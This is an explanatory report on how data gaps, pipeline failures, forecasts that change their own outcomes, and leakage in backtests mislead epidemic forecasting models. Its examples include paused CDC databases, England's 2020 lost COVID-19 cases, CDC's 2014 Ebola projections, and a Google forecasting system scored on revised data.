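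In January 2026 *Annals of Internal Medicine* published an audit of CDC's databases by Jacobs, Booth, Brewer and Freilich. According to AJMC's *Unexplained Pauses Hit Nearly Half of Monthly-Updated CDC Databases, Raising Transparency Concerns* (2026), the team reviewed 1,359 catalogue records on 28 October 2025 and found 82 databases that CDC had previously updated at least monthly. Of these, 44 were current. CDC had stopped updating the other 38 (46%) without explanation, though people could still open and download them. Of the 38, 34 had no entries from the previous six months.

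Of the 38 stopped databases, 33 dealt with vaccination, four with respiratory disease and one with drug overdose deaths. Most of the current databases, 38 of 44, covered infectious disease topics other than vaccination, so the audit is better evidence about vaccination data than about case counts. But vaccination rates are an input to scenario models like CDC's winter outlook, and a modeller who downloaded the latest vaccination coverage in October 2025 could have been using a figure from the spring.

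The federal government shutdown explains little of this. It ran from 1 October to 12 November 2025, according to Scientific American's *A ‘shadow CDC’ is scrambling to fill gaps in public health data*, but 34 of the databases had already gone months without an update. The shutdown is unlikely to explain the other four either, because the audit counted a database as current until 30 days after its next scheduled update. A weekly database last updated on 30 September would have been due on 7 October and counted as current until 6 November. On 2 December, nearly three weeks after the government reopened, only one of the 38 had resumed updates.

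Because of the same grace period, the audit would have missed most of the interruptions the shutdown did cause. On 18 November, Axios' *Health data staggers back post-shutdown* (2025) reported that CDC's wastewater data for COVID-19, flu and RSV had not changed since before the shutdown. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent department, said there was no issue beyond the normal return to operations. That is a reasonable explanation for the wastewater data but not for the data on whooping cough outbreaks, which Axios found had last been updated in June.

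Most of the unexplained pauses began in March and April 2025, when CDC was losing staff and had orders to cut spending by about $2.9 billion. Jacobs and colleagues could not establish why any one database stopped. Freilich told Scientific American that the team wondered whether the government had given vaccination data a lower priority for political reasons. HHS said changes to update schedules reflected routine data management. Some pauses may have been planned. Flu vaccination figures are seasonal, for instance, and a database for one winter can end in spring without anyone marking it as complete. Some databases have resumed since December 2025.

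Either way, a reader could not tell a finished database from a neglected one. Jacobs and colleagues call for federal databases to show whether updates are current, why any pause occurred, when to expect the next update and the criteria for resuming. These standards take little effort to meet, and parts of the government already follow some of them. HHS's *COVID-19 Hospital Data Coverage Summary* states that updates ended after 3 May 2024 because hospitals no longer had to report. That database had shown what percentage of hospitals complied with the reporting requirement.

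### Nearly 16,000 missing cases in England

Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, England's daily COVID-19 counts left out thousands of positive tests because some files carrying results from community testing sites had grown too large for an automated transfer. Public Health England (PHE), then the national public health agency, identified the problem overnight on Friday 2 October. *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) put the loss at 15,841 cases, 11,968 of them from the last three days.

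Popular accounts blamed an old Excel format with a fixed number of rows. In a letter to the UK Parliament on 12 October, Baroness Harding, who led the national testing and tracing service, denied that the format was the cause but confirmed that some Excel files had exceeded a size threshold. The difference matters little for surveillance because in both accounts the increase in tests made the files fail, so the count became less complete as the epidemic grew.

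The last three days were missing about 4,000 cases each. With roughly 7,000 reported a day, the dashboard was showing less than two-thirds of what it should have. The figures that weekend then included the whole backlog:

| Day | Reported UK cases |
|---|---|
| Friday 2 October | 6,968 |
| Saturday 3 October | 12,872 |
| Sunday 4 October | 22,961 |

Dawn's *Britain's coronavirus cases rise sharply to record level* (2020) gives the case counts for Friday and Saturday, and News Sniffer, which archives changes to news articles, has Sunday's. Daily cases appear to have more than tripled between Friday and Sunday. Without the 15,841 late cases, the weekend averages about 10,000 a day, close to what Friday's count would have been with its missing cases included.

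A model that used counts by publication date would have learned from a plateau that never happened, followed by an explosion that never happened. Averaging over seven days would not have helped much, because the backlog adds about 2,260 cases a day to the average for as long as both weekend days stay in the window. Counts by the date of the swab put each late case back where it belongs, so the spike disappears and only the temporary dip remains. (The delays themselves could still mislead a nowcast later, as they do after any backlog.)

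The dashboard carried a note that the weekend's figures were "artificially high". The note helps people who read the dashboard, but a program that downloads only the numbers doesn't receive it.

Harding told Parliament that the missing cases had not substantially changed the official assessment of the epidemic. She was defending a service she ran, but there is reason to believe her. Official analysts used swab dates and already allowed for late results. An Office for National Statistics (ONS) survey, which tested a sample of the population and could not have been affected by the lost files, also showed infections rising rapidly in those weeks.

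*Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event* (Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues, 2023) compared affected cases with others from the same days and found that the loss delayed contact tracing by three days on average. Among non-household contacts of the people whom the affected cases had infected, 7.9% caught the virus, against 5.9% in the comparison group. There was no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths, although an earlier modelling study had suggested 30–40% more deaths. Tracing was also slow in the comparison group, so the two groups differed less than they might seem to.

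### Labels and change logs

The easiest way to guard against a pipeline change is to record it. CDC does this reasonably well for its current hospital dataset. CDC's *Weekly Hospital Respiratory Data (HRD) Metrics by Jurisdiction* (2025) separates the dates when reporting was mandatory from those when it was voluntary, and CDC's *Weekly United States Hospitalization Metrics by Jurisdiction* (2026) explains that the older dataset closed because of the November 2024 transition. But these notes are in the datasets' written descriptions. If the data included a column marking each week as mandatory or voluntary, a program could exclude or adjust the voluntary weeks automatically.

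Some publishers, such as the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) with its dengue data, revise past counts without keeping a public log. *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting* therefore used copies of PAHO's database downloaded every Monday from June 2022 to February 2023. The downloads were later automated, but changes to PAHO's web application sometimes broke them.

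Rules can also require an agency to announce problems. On 8 October 2020, within a week of discovering the lost cases, Public Health England published its surveillance report at 5pm instead of 2pm. In *Official Statistics*, a letter to the agency's chief executive, the Office for Statistics Regulation complained about the delay, and the UK Statistics Authority's *PHE National flu and COVID19 surveillance report* (2020) records it as a breach of the code for official statistics. The regulator accepted that agencies may need to delay a release but wanted them to communicate delays clearly. American databases went without updates for half a year with less explanation than was required for this three-hour delay. A rule on timeliness does not address errors in figures published on time.

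### Overlap periods and break terms

When an agency replaces one system with another, it can run both for a while and measure the difference. Delphi compared hospital data from the older HHS series and the NHSN series on the dates they share. The two were largely equivalent, but the HHS numbers were substantially lower in Louisiana, Nevada and Tennessee, in Georgia until 2023, and in Puerto Rico in late 2020 and early 2021. A forecaster who checked only the national totals would have joined the series and put an artificial jump into the training data for those places.

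An overlap can't help when the change is to a legal duty, because hospitals are either obliged to report or they aren't. A model can then include a break term:

log(reported count) = log(expected count under the old rules) + β × B

Here B is 0 before the change and 1 after it, and exp(β) is the factor by which the change multiplies the count, so it is 1.2 if the new rules add 20%. Estimating β from counts alone is difficult, because they can't separate a change in reporting from a change in infections in the same week. A period counted both the old way and the new way would make the estimate possible, as would a second signal that the change did not affect. Even when β is estimated well, the model assumes that this factor stays constant, which is wrong for a change like the one to influenza-like illness.

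Flu forecasters face this problem whenever they need older data. When FluSight switched to hospital admissions in 2021, they had little earlier admissions data to train on. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) used transfer learning and data from two older systems to extend the admissions series back to 2012. One flu model that Delphi ran in 2024–25 trained on rescaled admissions and older series together. Rescaling corrects the level of a series but not its timing. If clinic visits peak a week before admissions, the model still learns peaks that are a week early.

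### Rules for missing numbers

A model should treat a missing count as unknown rather than zero. This requires data that distinguish the two, as the Canadian records do wherever the original documents allow it. The model can then skip the missing week during fitting instead of treating it as a week without disease.

Filling a reporting gap with estimates is risky. Washington State sent no weekly reports of Legionnaires' disease and related infections for weeks 22 to 51 of 2018, then reported the cases at the end of the year. *Evolution and main causes of the rising legionellosis incidence* spread the 34 affected cases across the gap using the weekly pattern of 2013 and 2014. This is sensible for a study of long-term trends, but it would erase any real cluster in those weeks, and an outbreak detector trained on the result would treat that period as normal.

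Frozen values need a separate check because they look like valid data. The simplest is an alarm that goes off when a feed's newest date is older than it should be. If a feed attaches new dates to old values, a check for exact repeats can catch it. When counts average 1,000 a week and vary only by chance, two consecutive weeks have the same count less than 1% of the time. In a county averaging one case a week, this happens about 31% of the time, so the check would raise too many false alarms to be useful.

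Rules for excluding bad reporters have similar trade-offs. *A comparative study of influenza surveillance systems and administrative data in England* removed hospital trusts, the organisations that run public hospitals, if they reported zero flu admissions on more than 90% of days between 2 October 2022 and 21 May 2023. A trust that reported flu admissions on each of the first 24 days and then wrongly sent zeros for the remaining 208 would have been kept. A stricter threshold would remove it, but might also remove small trusts that had few flu admissions.

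Under CDC's missing-data rules for weekly Rt estimates, staff monitor total emergency visits for signs of an outage, such as one caused by a software update or a cyberattack. According to *A vision for estimation of the instantaneous reproductive number*, they can then withhold the estimate for the affected area, or drop the bad days and let the model infer them. Total visits are useful to monitor because a real fall in flu barely changes them, while a hospital's disconnection lowers the counts of flu visits and other visits together. The check would miss a change that affected only flu, such as a new diagnostic code. Dropping days works better in the middle of a series than at the end, where the model has no later data to help it fill the gap.

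CDC has relied on warnings for its hospital forecasts. In April 2024 its *COVID-19 forecasts* (2024) advised caution with forecasts for Arkansas, California and New Mexico until CDC could resolve technical problems with those states' data. In March 2025 CDC warned that lower reporting rates could affect the validity of its flu forecasts. Such warnings help only once the agency knows something is wrong with the data, and in England it took eight days to find out.

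## When a prediction changes the outcome it predicted

Even when data are complete and timely, a good forecast can look wrong because people acted on it. Intervention feedback is the effect that actions taken because of a prediction have on the outcome and on later training data. For example, a forecast of a surge can prompt measures that prevent the surge, so the forecast misses. The averted surge then enters the training data, where it looks like one that faded on its own.

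### A threshold that no forecast can satisfy

Suppose a region is heading for 1,000 hospital admissions next month. If the forecast is 800 or more, the region's health department brings in measures that cut admissions to 600.

| Forecast | Measures | Admissions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Yes | 600 | 400 too high |
| 800 | Yes | 600 | 200 too high |
| 799 | No | 1,000 | 201 too low |
| 600 | No | 1,000 | 400 too low |

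Suppose a health department intervenes whenever forecast admissions reach 800, so that every forecast of 800 or more leads to 600 admissions and every lower forecast leads to 1,000. No single number can come true, even if the forecaster understands the disease and the department's rule perfectly. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, call this the prophet's dilemma. Their example is a forecast of rising COVID-19 cases that leads policy makers to impose social distancing, which stops the rise. Giving a probability doesn't help. If a surge is certain unless officials act, acting always prevents it, and they act whenever its forecast chance exceeds 50%, then a forecast of 60% leads to no surge and a forecast of 40% leads to one.

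Feedback also undermines scoring, because proper scores such as WIS reward honest forecasts only if the forecast does not affect the outcome. The most accurate forecast in the table is 800, which misses by 200. If the measures worked better and cut admissions to 500, a forecast of 800 would miss by 300, while a forecast of 799, which would not trigger the measures, would miss by only 201. A forecaster who wanted the best score would publish 799, and 1,000 people would go to hospital instead of 500.

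### Performative prediction and stable points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general theory. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Let D(θ) be the distribution of the data that result when an agency uses a model with parameters θ, and let ℓ be the loss, a measure of error. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that θ* itself produces:

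θ* = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ*)

Retraining a stable model returns the same model. The threshold example has no stable point. Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar toy case in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. If the region's department refitted its model to the latest outcome each time, it would forecast 1,000, then 600, then 1,000 again, and miss by 400 every time.

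A gradual response behaves better. Suppose the department scales its effort to the forecast, so that admissions are 1,000 − 0.4 × forecast. A forecast of 1,000 gives 600 admissions. Refitting then gives forecasts of 600, 760, 696 and 722, which settle at about 714, and a forecast of 714 comes true. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges like this if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) and

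ε < γ / β

Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model, γ is how strongly the loss curves, and β is its smoothness constant. For squared error, γ/β is 1, so the example converges because 0.4 is less than 1. If each extra forecast admission prevented 1.2 admissions, the errors would grow with every refit.

The theorem doesn't cover thresholds, because a tiny change in the forecast can switch the measures on or off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, get around this by choosing at random among several models. They prove that a stable mixture always exists, meaning that no single model would have had a lower loss on the data the mixture produced. In the threshold example, such a mixture would forecast just under 800 half the time and just over 800 the other half, and every forecast would miss by about 200. Retraining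 would not reduce this error, so a stable mixture can still be of little use to a hospital planning its beds.

An accurate forecast isn't necessarily the most useful one. With the gradual response, a forecast of 714 is exactly right, and 714 people go to hospital. A forecast of 1,000 would have been 400 too high, but only 600 people would have gone to hospital.

### Surges that seem to fade by themselves

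Suppose that in each of a region's last five surges, hospital admissions reached 500 a week, officials brought in measures, and admissions fell to 300 within a month. A model trained only on admissions learns to predict a fall to 300 after admissions reach 500. In the next surge it forecasts that fall, so officials see no reason to act, and admissions keep rising. The model would have passed a backtest because officials acted in every past surge, but it stays accurate only if they keep acting regardless of its forecast.

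Models based on the biology of transmission can make a related error if they leave out behaviour. Suppose Rt falls from 2 to 0.8 because people have cut their contacts by 60%. Such a model may attribute the fall to immunity, which would mean that 60% of the population had already been infected. When people start meeting again, Rt returns to nearly 2 while the model still predicts decline. *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior* concludes that these models misestimate both how transmissible a disease is and how many people it will eventually infect.

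COVID-19 models often left out changes in policy or human behaviour. According to *Implicit feedback policies for COVID-19*, only one of the models used to forecast deaths explicitly assumed that policy would change as the pandemic got worse. *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model* (Hong, Das and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 276 modelling studies of COVID-19 interventions, of which only 38% tried to include human behaviour.

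### Looking harder where the model points

Predictions can also change what an agency finds by changing where it looks. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 restaurants, and 10% in each have serious violations. In the first year, inspectors happen to find a few more violations in district A. A model trained on these counts flags A, so the department moves 50 inspections there from B.

| Year | Inspections, A and B | Violations found, A and B | Share of inspections finding a violation |
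|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 and 150 | 17 and 13 | 11% and 9% |
| 2 | 200 and 100 | 20 and 10 | 10% and 10% |

The model's prediction appears to have come true, and retraining on the second year's counts will make the model more confident, even though the districts are identical. Dividing violations by inspections corrects the error here because the inspectors chose restaurants at random. If they had visited the most suspicious restaurants first, each extra inspection would have found fewer violations on average, and the flagged district would have looked cleaner than it was. The share of disease tests that come back positive can mislead for the same reason.

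In disease surveillance, the same process raises the share of cases detected wherever a model flags a problem. Memon and colleagues model this by making surveillance data depend on past policy as well as on the epidemic. Their argument is theoretical, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in practice.

In some programmes, acting on a prediction can both raise and lower the recorded count. If a model flags a neighbourhood for lead, more blood tests will find more poisoned children, while repairs to old paint will reduce the number poisoned. With overdoses, more thorough toxicology testing adds to the recorded number, while handing out naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, reduces deaths. The two effects could cancel out, so a steady count doesn't show that the prediction had no effect.

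To measure the feedback, a department needs a comparison that the model did not influence, which a cutoff can provide. Farina and Perdomo cite evidence from Wisconsin public schools, which gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff. The graduation rate jumped at the cutoff. Students just above and just below it are nearly alike, so the jump reflects the effect of being flagged. A department could compare neighbourhoods on either side of an inspection cutoff in the same way if it kept the original scores, though few neighbourhoods may be close to the cutoff.

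### CDC's Ebola projections

People often defend pandemic projections that turned out wrong by saying that the projections prompted a response that changed the outcome. CDC's 2014 projections for Ebola in West Africa are a good test of this claim.

Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, used a spreadsheet model called EbolaResponse to extrapolate the trend of August 2014, when cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone were doubling about every 20 days. The model projected that, without further action or changes in behaviour, the two countries would have 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for underreporting. Chretien, Riley and George (2015), in *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, reported more than 28,000 cases by November 2015, including those in Guinea. As a forecast, the lower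 figure was nearly 20 times too high.

But CDC presented it as a conditional forecast. In the same report, the agency projected that the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January if about 70% of patients were effectively isolated by late December, and it called the higher projections "very unlikely" if countries rapidly put the planned measures in place. Frieden and Damon (2015) say in *Ebola in West Africa* that the projection was key to increasing the speed and scale of the response, though both worked at CDC and were judging their own agency. The table compares the projections for Liberia with what happened.

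| Cumulative cases in Liberia by | Projected without further action | Projected with urgent action | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2014 | 2,618 | – | 2,407 |
| 31 October 2014 | about 23,000 | – | 6,525 |
| 21 January 2015 | – | 10,000–27,000 | 8,500–24,000 |

The first row is evidence that the model was reasonable over short periods. Its estimate was about 9% too high in Liberia less than two weeks after the last data point, and about 8% too low in Sierra Leone after a similar period. The match in the last row is weaker evidence than it seems, because it supports the model only if Liberia isolated patients on roughly the schedule the scenario assumed. Frieden and Damon infer from the match itself that it did.

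The timing is a bigger problem for the claim. CDC published its report on 26 September. *Evidence for Declining Numbers of Ebola Cases*, by Nyenswah, Westercamp and colleagues, reports that admissions to Ebola treatment units in Montserrado County, which includes the capital, Monrovia, peaked that week at 255 and had fallen by about two-thirds by late October. Symptoms appear about six days after infection on average, so most of the patients admitted in the peak week had probably caught the virus before publication. *The impact of control strategies and behavioural changes* dates the decline in transmission in Lofa County, also in Liberia, to early August, when the local treatment centre was expanding. Care-seeking there roughly doubled over the outbreak, and isolating those who sought care cut the number of people they infected by an estimated 62%.

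People did act, and their actions worked, but much of this happened before the projection came out. Officials may have seen earlier drafts, and the report mentions recent commitments from the American government and international organisations. *Ebola and Its Control in Liberia, 2014–2015* lists six reasons for Liberia's success, including government leadership, international assistance and communities' own efforts, and concludes that no single factor explains it.

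The estimated effect of the treatment units also explains only about 14% of the gap between the 23,000 cases projected and the 6,525 reported. *Effectiveness of Ebola Treatment Units and Community Care Centers* (Washington and Meltzer, 2015) estimates that admitting patients to the units alone prevented 2,244 cases in Liberia between 23 September and 31 October. Care in the community, safer burials and greater caution would account for some of the rest, and error in the projection may as well.

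That error could have been large because the projection extended nearly five months beyond the data. Cases that double every 20 days multiply about 150-fold in that time, but only about 56-fold if they double every 25 days. Meltzer and colleagues suggested that a limit of about three months might be more appropriate. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, warn more generally that some common modelling practices produce large errors and overconfidence, so the errors "mask their own presence".

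The claim that CDC's projection turned out wrong because it prompted people to act is partly right. The epidemic diverged from the no-action projection mainly because people acted, but publishing the projection caused only some of that action.

### A COVID-19 forecast that was too low

Successful measures reduce cases, so they can only explain forecasts that were too high. The American COVID-19 case forecasts were too low at the start of the winter 2020 wave. Feedback could still be responsible if officials relaxed measures in response to the low forecasts, as in the last row of the threshold example, but that would need evidence. The models' persistent weakness at turning points is a simpler explanation.

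If a forecast was self-defeating, meaning it was wrong because people acted on it, there should be evidence that distinguishes it from a bad forecast. Dated records should show that officials saw the forecast and acted on it early enough to affect the cases it predicted. The estimated effect of those actions should be about as large as the forecast's error. The forecast should also have been nearly accurate in places that received it but did not act.

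### Forecasts that state the action

The simplest remedy is to replace the single forecast with one for each possible action. In the threshold example, "1,000 admissions without measures and 600 with them" is correct whatever the department does. Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the forecast affects the outcome solely through the stated action. If the figure of 1,000 frightens people into staying at home before the department has decided anything, the forecast has changed the outcome by another route, and "without measures" no longer describes the same conditions.

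In its January 2015 *Questions and Answers*, CDC explained that its September 2014 Ebola projections described what could happen if nobody tried to slow the epidemic. CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* projected only as far as 20 March 2015, with a baseline that assumed no further change in interventions or behaviour. Its lower bound assumed that 10% of cases would move from unprotected homes into treatment units or community care centres every 30 days.

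Conditional forecasts are harder to check because only one of the scenarios happens. Suppose a forecaster who favours strict measures predicts 600 admissions with them and invents a figure of 5,000 without them. Officials act, 600 people are admitted, and the forecaster gets a perfect score although nobody has tested the 5,000. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores generally fail to reward correct conditional forecasts. They offer alternatives, including a score that depends on how well the resulting decision turns out.

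Short-term forecasts avoid much of the problem, because many of the people who will be admitted to hospital next week are already infected. Boeken and colleagues point to COVID-19 forecasters who limited themselves to short horizons for this reason. But a hospital that needs several months to train staff can't use a forecast for next week to plan that training.

### Recording what officials did

To stop a model learning that surges fade by themselves, agencies can record each measure alongside the case counts. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a predictor of what would happen if nobody had deployed the model. The calculation needs two things: how outcomes depend on the actions taken, which can come from data collected since deployment, and how often people took those actions before deployment. If admissions are 600 with measures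 and 1,000 without, and officials used to take measures in a quarter of such situations, the prediction is

0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 1,000 = 900

Under the paper's assumptions, this predictor is performatively stable, so retraining it on data it has influenced doesn't change it. But if officials have acted on every high forecast, the records contain no example of a serious surge without measures, and the 1,000 has to come from another source.

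A record that a rule was in force also doesn't show whether people followed it. Memon and colleagues cite a national study in Kenya in which only 12% of people reported not wearing masks, while direct observation suggested that nearly 90% did not comply. A model trained on data that marked those weeks as "masks required" would estimate that masks have very little effect.

### Models with behaviour inside them

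Another approach includes people's reactions in the model. Hong and colleagues start from an SEIR model, which moves people from susceptible to exposed, infectious and recovered, and multiply its transmission rate by 1 − x, where x is the share of people taking precautions. That share rises when infections are common and falls when they are rare. They estimated the strength of these responses from 120 days of hospital data in four American states during the first year of COVID-19, then compared the model's forecast errors with those of the same model without the behavioural term.

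| State | Change in error, 60 days ahead | Change in error, 90 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | −34% | −50% |
| Arizona | −56% | −42% |
| California | −47% | −31% |
| Colorado | −5% | +6% |

In the first three states, the plain model predicted that infections would drop quickly, but they surged again. In Colorado, seasonal changes in transmission were enough to produce the next wave, so including behaviour added little. The comparison gives the new model an advantage, because Hong and colleagues fitted four behavioural parameters to each state, while the plain model had no parameters to fit. They also estimated infections from hospital data recorded about nine days later, so a live forecast would have had to start from an earlier date.

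*SL-BiLEM* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for policy and media coverage. It multiplies the basic transmission rate by three factors, for policy, media coverage and compliance. Each has the form 1 − ρx, where x is the strength of the influence, from 0 to 1, and ρ is the largest reduction it can cause. With the paper's default settings, Rt starts at 3. A strict lockdown (x = 0.9, ρ = 0.5) multiplies transmission by 0.55, and moderate compliance (x = 0.5, ρ = 0.4) by 0.8, so Rt falls to about 1.3. A small neural network estimates compliance from case data, constrained so that compliance can't fall as risk rises or jump too far in a day.

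Wang and colleagues trained models on 20 days with only mild measures, then tested them on 15 days of strict lockdown, a policy absent from the training data.

| Model | Error without the lockdown | Error during the lockdown | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network for time series (TCN) | 7.32 | 90.9 | 1,142% |
| Neural network with epidemic structure (EARTH) | 8.85 | 34.2 | 287% |
| SEIR with a policy step | 9.95 | 21.9 | 120% |
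| SL-BiLEM | 7.12 | 10.9 | 53% |

The result suggests that a model that includes some information about how measures work performs better than one that extends past patterns. Even the simple SEIR model, which includes the date of the measures, beat both neural networks. However, Wang and colleagues don't identify the source of the lockdown data, and the real outbreaks they used to test SL-BiLEM were small. Two lasted 14 days, one on a cruise ship and one at a boarding school. The third dataset, from Illinois schools, had 47 observations, and a simple model that cut transmission once cases passed a threshold did slightly better on it than SL-BiLEM.

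The checks of SL-BiLEM's estimates of what a different policy would have done used simulated epidemics with known answers. The estimated effects were at least 85% accurate in all 27 experiments, but changing the basic transmission rate by 20% could change an estimated effect by up to 114%. The ranking of policies stayed the same in 95% of the sensitivity runs. SL-BiLEM assumes that compliance depends only on current risk and policy, so it can't represent people who grow tired of the same rules.

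Neither model removes the dilemma, because officials can still change policy after reading its forecast. SL-BiLEM needs the future policy as an input, so its forecasts are also conditional on that policy.

### Random assignment

Randomised rollout would give the clearest evidence of the effect of acting on a forecast. Suppose 40 counties have forecasts above the threshold, and the state can send extra vaccination teams to only 20 of them this month. If it chooses the 20 by lottery, the difference in outcomes between the two groups estimates the teams' effect. The state can also check the forecasts against outcomes in the untreated counties, which it can't do in the treated ones. Farina and Perdomo's mixture instead randomises the choice of model and doesn't measure the effect of the response.

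A lottery is easiest to defend when supplies are already short, and it can decide who receives them first without denying them to anyone. Frieden and Damon report that the Ebola response included a phased-introduction vaccine trial among health workers in Sierra Leone, though the trial did not test a response to a forecast.

The method has practical limits. A government can't randomise a national lockdown, because it applies to every county at once. Small effects are also hard to detect. If admissions vary between similar counties with a standard deviation of 300, the difference between two groups of 20 has a standard error of about 95. The trial would easily detect a reduction of 400 admissions per county but would probably miss a reduction of 100. Vaccinating one county also protects its neighbours, because infections cross county lines, and this makes the measured effect too small.

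Inspections are easier to randomise because each one is a separate decision. In the restaurant example, the department could choose 60 of its 300 inspections by lottery, 30 in each district, and compare the districts on those alone. At a violation rate of 10%, each group of 30 would find about three violations a year, so the department would have to pool several years of results to tell whether the districts' violation rates differed.

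## Testing a model on the data as they stood at the time

Few agencies can randomly assign counties to receive a forecast, so most of what they know about a model before adopting it comes from a backtest, which tests the model on past periods as if it had been running then. A backtest can cover several seasons in an afternoon. It can also give a better score than the model could have achieved in live use, because developers now have information that nobody had at the time.

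### The rolling backtest

The usual design goes through a past season one week at a time. In the earlier backfill example, cases for the week ending 7 November rose from 800 in the first report to 1,000 in the third. A rolling backtest on those data works like this:

1. Choose a past date, say 20 November, and load the vintage of that date. It has 930 cases for the week ending 7 November and 880 for the week ending 14 November.
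2. Fit the model to that vintage alone, including any choice of settings.
3. Save the model's predictions for the coming weeks, with their intervals.
4. Move on to 27 November, load that day's vintage, then fit and predict again.
5. After the last week, score all the saved predictions against settled data.

The test takes its inputs and outcomes from different versions of the same dataset. It gives the model the early counts because a forecaster would have had nothing better at the time, and it scores the predictions against the settled counts because they are the best record of what happened.

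### What revised data do to a score

Downloading today's file and cutting it off at each past date is much easier than using the data as they stood at the time. Suppose true cases in the example grow by 10% a week, from 1,000 to 1,100 to 1,210, and two simple models predict the week ending 21 November. One uses the latest count as its prediction, and the other first divides that count by 0.80 to allow for late reports.

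| Model | From the vintage | Error | From settled data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the latest count | 880 | 330 | 1,100 | 110 |
| Corrects for late reports, then repeats | 1,100 | 110 | 1,375 | 165 |

On settled data, the first model's error is a third of what it would have been in live use. The ranking also reverses, so a developer who trusted this backtest would remove the correction the model needs.

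Economists met this problem long ago, because governments revise figures such as national output for years after publishing them. *The Hidden Look-Ahead* (2026), a study of the same mistake in electricity forecasting, recounts how Croushore and Stark built a set of quarterly vintages in 2001 and showed a year later that errors can look deceptively low on revised data. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) cites work by Koenig, Dolmas and Piger in which the vintages used to estimate an equation affected its accuracy on new data. In the example, a model trained on first reports paired with settled outcomes would learn to raise the latest count by a quarter, but a model trained only on settled data would not.

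### Tuning on the test season

Information also leaks when developers use the test season to choose the model. Suppose a team writes 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each version's season score by about 5% (one standard deviation). The version with the best score will look, on average, about 9% better than it really is. That apparent advantage disappears the next season, and the agency may wrongly conclude that the model has degraded.

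The remedy is to choose settings using only data from weeks before the one being predicted. This is difficult because developers may already know which methods did well in a published season. If they start from those methods, they have tuned on that season before writing any code.

### Language models that have read about the test period

A language model in a forecasting system may have been trained on news reports and papers about the epidemic it is being tested on. Using only the case counts available at the time doesn't remove that information. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls this parametric leakage, because the information is in the model's parameters, and distinguishes it from feature leakage, where the inputs include something that was unavailable at the time. Cleaning the dataset removes feature leakage but not parametric leakage.

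One way to limit a language model's use of what it learned about an epidemic in training is to remove identifying details from the prompt. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to simulate how people responded to COVID-19 in France, with prompts that left out calendar dates and described the virus generically. A second version also removed the country's name and replaced the numbers with descriptions of level and trend, while a third named the disease, the country and the week. If the simulated behaviour changes once the prompt names the epidemic, the model is probably using what it learned in training. An unchanged result doesn't rule this out, because the model may have recognised the epidemic without the identifying details.

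Giving the model a search engine can also expose it to later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested a language model on past questions, using web pages that a search engine had dated before the cutoff. Some of those pages contained later information. The study measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), where lower is better. With leak-free pages the model scored 0.24, no better than without any pages and barely better than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% every time. With strongly leaking pages it scored 0.108, about what a forecaster would get by always giving 67% to the outcome that occurred.

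Outsiders can't easily check what data a pretrained model was trained on. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark for time-series forecasting, relies on developers to report any overlap between training and test data, because detecting it automatically is still an unsolved problem. Its rules don't count the same data at a different frequency as overlap. That would be a serious gap for disease data, since a model trained on daily hospital admissions has in effect been trained on the weekly totals too.

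### An 11% gain on COVID-19 admissions

The best-documented case of leakage in epidemic forecasting involves Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026). ERA uses a language model to rewrite a forecasting program, runs and scores the new version, and uses a search procedure to choose which version to develop next. Each run of the COVID-19 experiment took 2,000 such steps.

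The team tested ERA on weekly COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season, predicting the current week and the next three. For each period, ERA chose a program by its score on the preceding six weeks, a sound way to avoid tuning on the test season. ERA's average WIS was 25.9, 11% better than the 29.1 of the CDC hub's ensemble.

But ERA used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, while the hub's teams had only the data available each week. Aygün and colleagues disclosed this in their methods section but did not measure its effect. Soon after the preprint appeared, a forecaster who had submitted to the COVID-19 hub raised the concern in a blog post, *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting* (2025), noting that models with strong historical results had often failed in live forecasting, partly because of backfill.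 The forecaster found the gain intriguing but said it needed a live test.

Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, measured the effect using files that the Google team shared with them. They grouped the forecasts by how much the last data point available at the time later changed, then compared the two models within each group. A relative WIS below 1 means that Google's model did better.

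| Later revision of the last data point | Share of forecasts | Google's WIS relative to the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
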